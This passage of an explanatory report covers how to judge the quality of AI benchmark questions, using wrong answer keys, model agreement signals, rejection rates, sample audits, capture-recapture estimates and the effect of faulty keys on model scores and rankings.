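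"Wrong" in that study means different from the key, so faulty keys account for some of the 79%, but probably not most of it. Yue and Vance's precision of over 90% came from using recent models on MMLU, where those models seldom make the same mistake. The same rule would produce far more false alarms with weaker models, or on questions at the limit of what models know.

The same researchers looked for signs that distinguish right from wrong agreement. They measured how much the reasons behind the eight answers varied in meaning. On MedQA, a randomly chosen wrong consensus showed more variation than a randomly chosen right one only 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also gave the models evidence against their answer and asked again. The models abandoned 14% to 27% of wrong answers and 3% to 6% of right ones, so a changed answer is a useful warning, but this test misses most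 wrong answers.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not replace a second opinion. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gave models each question eight times with the options in different orders. When a language model chose the same answer all eight times, that answer was still wrong in 18% to 22% of cases.

Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors by Jev, a model that judges texts against written criteria. Three language models, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, each repeated 80 or 81 of them. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Others are hard to defend, including 11 medical cases on which the physicians had been unanimous.

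Agreement among models is a reason to review a question, but not enough to change its answer key. An expert who answers the question before seeing the key should also answer before seeing the models' choice.

### Wrong keys that raise no flag

A signal based on disagreement can't find an error in the answer key when the models give the same wrong answer. If the models have learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the key, the question looks easy and sound.

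A model may also have memorised the benchmark, including its errors, in which case it will repeat a wrong answer from the key and be marked correct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of medical questions, the strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions. The models may have guessed some of these from distinctive options, but the result suggests that they had seen many of the questions in training.

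Auditors can reduce this problem by using sufficiently strong models trained before the benchmark came out, or by rewording a question and changing its details. If a model answers the altered versions correctly but gives the key's answer on the original wording, an expert should check the key.

Neither step will find a misconception that the models share with everyone who wrote about the subject. To find these, experts need to recheck a random sample of the questions that no method has flagged. Mixing the sample with the flagged questions, without telling reviewers which are which, also keeps them from looking for faults only where they expect them. MMLU-Redux could show that unanimity missed 51 wrong keys only because its experts had checked questions whether or not all twelve models disagreed with the key.

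## Calculating rejection rates and the errors that remain

CUS-QA's 22% rejection rate is an average of six rates ranging from 13% to 46%. Such rates help show where a team had trouble with its candidate questions, but estimating how many faults remain requires other evidence.

### The rates behind CUS-QA's 22%

Libovický and colleagues report the number of questions before and after filtering for each country and question type, so readers can calculate the rejection rates.

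| Questions | Collected | Kept | Discarded | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, text | 1,242 | 1,080 | 162 | 13% |
| Slovak, text | 1,203 | 972 | 231 | 19% |
| Ukrainian, text | 889 | 755 | 134 | 15% |
| Czech, picture | 596 | 456 | 140 | 23% |
| Slovak, picture | 329 | 238 | 91 | 28% |
| Ukrainian, picture | 740 | 403 | 337 | 46% |
| All | 4,999 | 3,904 | 1,095 | 22% |

Picture questions made up a third of the collection but more than half of the discards, so a country's overall discard rate depends partly on how many of its questions were about pictures. The team discarded 29% of all the Ukrainian questions and 21% of the Slovak ones, mainly because pictures were the subject of 45% of the Ukrainian questions but only 21% of the Slovak ones. The team discarded a smaller share of the Ukrainian text questions than of the Slovak ones, so the higher total isn't evidence that the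 Ukrainian annotators wrote worse questions. With the Slovak mix of questions, the Ukrainian rate would have been about 22%.

The table can't explain why picture questions did worse, because it doesn't separate the four grounds for rejection.

### Comparing rejection rates

Teams that use language models to write candidate questions often reject far more of them. *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026) used a small model to write candidates for a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia pictures, working from captions and database facts, and annotators rejected 85.5% of them. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) used four models to write questions about government datasets and kept 211 of 1,840 for its benchmark, DataGovBench.

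*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes HumbleBench, which tests whether models notice when none of the answers offered fits a picture. Four members of the team checked 41,843 candidate questions written by GPT-4-Turbo and deleted 45% of them.

In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn questions about Indonesian customs into two-step puzzles, in which a model must first identify a province from a clue. They rated a random sample of 3,000 candidates and found that 57% had no substantive faults, while 26% had serious ones, such as a false statement or wording that gave away the answer.

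| Benchmark | Who wrote the candidates | Candidates checked by people | Result | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUS-QA | 26 people | 4,999 | 22% rejected | Four grounds, one total |
| HumbleBench | A model | 41,843 | 45% rejected, 11% corrected | Criteria listed; rates by question type |
| WikiVQABench | A model | 2,369 | 85.5% rejected | Three reasons, not counted |
| DataGovBench | Four models | 1,840, less 114 that a model test removed | 88.5% rejected, including the 114 | Four reasons, each counted |
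| Indonesian puzzles | A model | 3,000, as a sample | 57% acceptable as written, 8% with minor faults, 35% worse | Counted by severity |

The table is only weak evidence that people write better questions than models. The tasks differ, and a team that can easily generate thousands of candidates has little reason to keep a doubtful one. The counts also start at different stages of selection. Models had already selected the DataGovBench candidates from a larger set, so the rejection rate for all the questions the models wrote must be higher than 88.5%. CUS-QA's annotators did much of their selecting before they wrote anything.

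Repairs also affect the rejection rate. Tong and colleagues corrected 11% of their candidate questions. If they had discarded those questions instead, their rejection rate would have been 56%.

Nor is a rejection rate an error rate. Hasegawa and colleagues discarded 1,629 questions:

| Reason | Questions | Share of discards |
|---|---|---|
| The answer would not be a useful finding | 611 | 38% |
| Nobody could interpret the data without missing background information | 550 | 34% |
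| The question was ambiguous | 354 | 22% |
| All four models gave the same answer, so the question was probably too easy | 114 | 7% |

The first and last reasons, which account for 45% of the discards, concern questions that didn't suit the benchmark. An example of a useless finding is the average latitude and longitude of a set of places, which may be a point in the ocean. Wrong answers don't appear in the table because annotators corrected the code that produced them.

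### Why a higher rate need not mean a cleaner set

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad questions and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The table shows the results for two sets of 1,000 candidate questions.

| | 10% of candidates bad | 50% of candidates bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad questions rejected | 90 of 100 | 450 of 500 |
| Good questions rejected | 45 of 900 | 25 of 500 |
| Rejection rate | 13.5% | 47.5% |
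| Questions left | 865 | 525 |
| Bad questions left | 10 | 50 |
| Residual error rate | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The second set has the higher rejection rate and about eight times the residual error rate, although the same reviewer checked both.

This holds for any reviewer who is imperfect but better than chance. Let b be the share of candidates that are bad, c the share of bad questions that the reviewer catches and f the share of good questions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The rejection rate R and the residual error rate r are

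R = bc + (1 − b)f

r = b(1 − c) / (1 − R).

Dividing the bad questions that remain by the good ones that remain gives

r / (1 − r) = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − c) / (1 − f)].

The last factor depends only on the reviewer. Here it is 0.10 / 0.95, so the review divides the ratio of bad to good questions by 9.5, whatever the ratio was at the start. If b rises, r rises too, and so does R as long as c is greater than f. So when two teams have equally good reviewers, the team with the higher rejection rate ends up with a larger share of bad questions in its benchmark.

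A higher rejection rate can also come from a stricter reviewer, and then the benchmark may be cleaner. Suppose a second reviewer catches 98% of bad questions but wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. If 10% of candidates are bad, this reviewer rejects 27.8% of all candidates, twice as many as the first, and leaves a residual error rate of 0.3%.

The rejection rate can fall without making the question set worse. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), by Harris, Grayson and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency, describes a benchmark of 8,090 multiple-choice questions about government health guidance. One model wrote the candidate questions and another screened them. In a test on an early version, the screening model flagged 44% of the questions, and removing these would have cut the share of faulty questions from about 16% to about 8%. The team then improved its instructions and used a better model to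 write the questions. The screening model flagged only 8% of the new candidates. When people later checked a sample of the finished benchmark, they judged 5.5% of the questions invalid.

The early filter's figures imply that it caught about 70% of the faulty questions but also discarded nearly 40% of the sound ones. Harris and colleagues were willing to accept this kind of loss because a model can always write more questions.

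### Working back from a rejection rate

A reader who knows how accurate the reviewers were can estimate how many candidates were bad. Rearranging the formula for R gives

b = (R − f) / (c − f).

Researchers use the same calculation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the verdicts of model judges (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). With the first reviewer's figures, a rejection rate of 13.5% gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, which is the correct figure.

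Teams rarely know c and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from items whose correct verdicts are known. If reviewers reject 45 of 50 planted faulty questions, the estimate of c is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%.

That uncertainty greatly affects the result. With a 22% rejection rate, as in CUS-QA, and a 5% false-rejection rate, the residual error rate would be about 6% if reviewers caught 79% of bad questions and about 1% if they caught 96%.

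The 46% rejection rate for CUS-QA's Ukrainian picture questions is even harder to interpret, because the published counts fit two very different explanations. If reviewers caught 90% of bad questions and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones, nearly half the candidates were bad, and about 9% of the remaining questions are too. If reviewers caught 90% of bad questions but only 10% of the candidates were bad, they must have wrongly rejected about 40% of the good ones, and fewer than 2% of the remaining questions are bad.

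When reviewers reject most candidates, the few bad questions they miss may still make up a large share of those kept. WikiVQABench kept 14.5% of its candidates. For no more than 5% of the kept questions to be bad, reviewers who wrongly rejected 5% of good questions would have had to catch about 99% of the bad ones. Some doubtful questions did get through. About 8% of the answer options in the finished benchmark are identifiers, such as the medical catalogue code D12.776.157.530.450.437, which few people or models could be expected to remember. An earlier filter was supposed to remove database properties of this kind.

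Permadi and colleagues report enough to estimate roughly how many questions were wrongly accepted or rejected. Three models judged all 22,164 candidate questions and accepted 12,939, a rejection rate of 42%. In a sample that people also judged, 78% of the questions the models accepted were acceptable, and the models accepted 82% of all the acceptable questions. If the same percentages held for the whole set, the models accepted about 2,800 faulty questions and rejected about 2,200 sound ones. Later checks corrected or removed some of the faulty questions, so the finished benchmark may contain fewer of them than this estimate.

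### Auditing a random sample

Checking a random sample of the finished benchmark is simpler. If auditors find 3 faults in 100 questions, the best estimate of the residual error rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 8%. The table uses the Wilson method, which works better than the usual margin-of-error formula when faults are rare.

| Faults found | Questions checked | 95% interval |
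|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 3 | 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 15 | 500 | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| 24 | 800 | 2.0% to 4.4% |
| 60 | 2,000 | 2.3% to 3.8% |

The 2023 review *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. Of the 80 published error rates it covers, 64 came from a subset of the data.

A team that only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough can check fewer questions. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) suggests acceptance sampling, a manufacturing method that uses a sample to accept or reject a whole batch. Suppose a team accepts a batch only if 100 sampled questions contain no more than one fault. A batch with 5% faulty questions would pass about 4% of the time, and one with 1% faulty questions would pass 74% of the time. Few bad batches would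 get through, but the team would have to recheck about a quarter of its good ones.

The audit of the UK public health benchmark is a good model. Harris and colleagues drew 800 questions at random, about a tenth of the total. Pairs of experts first reviewed 150 of them, and all the reviewers settled disagreements together. Individual reviewers then checked the other 650. The reviewers judged 5.5% of the 800 invalid, with an interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. At that rate, the full benchmark would contain about 445 invalid questions, and plausibly from 330 to 590.

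The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the auditors. When two experts judged 150 questions from the early version, they agreed on 81%, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.39. They found it hard to decide when a tempting wrong option became a second correct answer. Auditors who judged this differently could get a rate outside the interval.

The formula for b can also correct an audit. If auditors catch 80% of faults and never object to a sound question, a measured rate of 5.5% means a true rate of about 6.9%. If they also object to 2% of sound questions, the true rate is about 4.5%. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber missed faults even if auditors seldom object to sound questions.

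Audits can also reveal problems that a team's description of its methods gives no reason to expect. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked random samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. They found no valid items among 250 sampled from a machine-translated test, and no severely flawed items among 109 from a test that people had translated and adapted. Another benchmark was supposedly translated by human experts, but the correct answer to one question gave the country Turkey as "kalkúnn", the Icelandic word for the bird.

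### Comparing two reviewers' finds

Two reviewers who search the same questions independently can estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 faults and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, there are 24 / 0.60 = 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 36 different faults, so about four remain.

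The estimate is n₁n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number both found. Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish entering a Danish fjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). A common variant, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives 39.8 here. Webster and Kemp show that such estimates are often too small.

With benchmark questions, the estimate is likely to be too low for another reason. The method assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a fault the first reviewer missed as one the first reviewer found. But reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same kinds of fault. Suppose the set also contains 20 wrong keys that repeat a mistake from a textbook both reviewers trust. Neither reviewer finds any of them, so the estimate is still 40, although the true number is 60. Using reviewers with different backgrounds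 or different reference books would make the estimate more reliable.

False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the six questions that only the second reviewer flagged turn out to be sound, that reviewer has 18 real finds, all shared with the first reviewer, and the estimate falls to 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. A third person should therefore confirm every reported fault before anyone calculates the estimate.

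The team also has to record who found each fault. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method that doesn't require the number of faults found by more than one reviewer, but having that number should make the estimate more precise. Reviewers who discuss the questions as they go lose this information.

### What wrong keys do to a score

The effect of wrong answer keys on a model's score depends on how many there are and how often the model happens to match them. The observed accuracy is

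(1 − r)a + rg.

Here r is the share of items with a wrong key, a is the model's accuracy on the other items, and g is the share of wrong-key items on which the model gives the keyed answer and so gets a point it shouldn't. Questions that are too famous or too obscure but have correct keys don't count towards r.

If r is 0.10, a perfect model, with a = 1 and g = 0, would score 90%. The table lists three imperfect models.

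| Model | a | g | Calculation | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 | 81.5% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 | 72.5% |
| C | 88% | 30% | 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 82.2% |

Models A and B match wrong answer keys equally often, so they stay in the right order and the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 9. Model C is less accurate than A but scores higher because it matches more of the wrong keys, as a model that had memorised the benchmark might.

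The value of g varies widely with the kind of fault. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. It corrected the answers to 211 items, after which GPT-5.5 gained points on 190 and lost points on 5, so the model had matched only about 2% of the old answers. In the public health benchmark, models matched the key on about 60% of the invalid questions, because the usual fault was a second option as good as the keyed one. Harris and colleagues therefore put the highest expected score at about 97%, above the 94.5% that a model would get if it missed every invalid question.

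Wrong answer keys lower a model's score on some questions and raise it on others, and the two effects can nearly cancel out. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition tests, correcting the labels on one group of images raised the best model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3%. But about a quarter of the answers previously marked wrong were now marked right, and 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong.

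### When rankings change

A less accurate model C overtakes a more accurate model A when

r(g_C − g_A) > (1 − r)(a_A − a_C).

If 10% of the keys are wrong, C can outscore A only if it matches those wrong keys more often than A does, by more than nine times A's lead in accuracy. If A leads by 2 points, the difference must be more than 18 points. With 2% wrong keys, it must be more than 98 points, which is almost impossible. Rankings are therefore fairly safe when wrong keys are rare and the models are far apart in accuracy.

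This agrees with most of the evidence. Rankings barely changed when researchers removed suspect questions from four medical benchmarks or repaired Humanity's Last Exam. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that translation errors lower all models' scores by similar amounts, which leaves their order nearly the same. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the original and corrected rankings on one test had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. At 0.90, about one pair of models in twenty still changed places.

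Invalid questions can still change the order of leading models whose scores are close. On the public health benchmark, OpenAI's o1 got 93.3% of the valid questions right and GPT-4.1 got 93.0%. But GPT-4.1 matched the answer key on 78.6% of the invalid questions and o1 on 66.7%, so GPT-4.1 finished ahead overall, by 92.2% to 91.8%. Still, o1's lead on the valid questions amounted to about two questions and could easily have been luck.

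Faults that favour particular models can also distort rankings. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that some models agree with wrong answer keys unusually often. Simulations that add errors at random can't detect this. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that the ranking stayed much the same in 1,000 such simulations, but acknowledges that they don't rule out systematic bias.

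Badly written questions can also change how models rank. Balepur and colleagues compared model rankings on 12 full benchmarks with rankings on only the questions without writing errors. Models moved by up to two places, more than when the researchers removed the same number of questions at random.

Even when wrong reference answers don't change the ranking of models, they can badly distort the gaps between them. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues rechecked two benchmarks for translating English sentences into formal logic and found about 42% of the reference answers wrong in each. Gemma 4 led Qwen3 by 3.4 points on the original FOLIO and by 15.7 on the corrected version. Part of the increase may come from the improved list of logical symbols that the models received with the corrected questions.

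### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can make most of these calculations themselves if the paper gives the right figures.

| Figure to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates before and after each stage, and who or what wrote them | Calculate rejection rates from the same starting point |
| Rejections by reason and by type of question, with repairs counted separately | Distinguish faulty questions from unsuitable ones, and see where the trouble was |
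| Share of planted faults that reviewers caught, and share of sound questions they rejected | Estimate how many bad questions got through |
| Decisions of two independent reviewers on the same questions, before discussion | Judge consistency and estimate the faults that both missed |
| Number of faults in a random sample of the finished benchmark, with the sample size and 95% interval | Estimate the residual error rate |
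| Each model's score with and without the questions known to be faulty | See whether the ranking depends on them |

Counting rejections by reason takes almost no effort if reviewers record their reasons as they go. *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-sciences benchmark, does this for its last stage, where experts rejected 397 questions. They rejected 214 of these because the questions, though technically correct, were about trivial details of a scientific paper.

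If a team has time for only one extra check, it should audit a random sample of the finished set. At five minutes per question, auditing 500 of CUS-QA's 3,904 questions would take about 42 hours.
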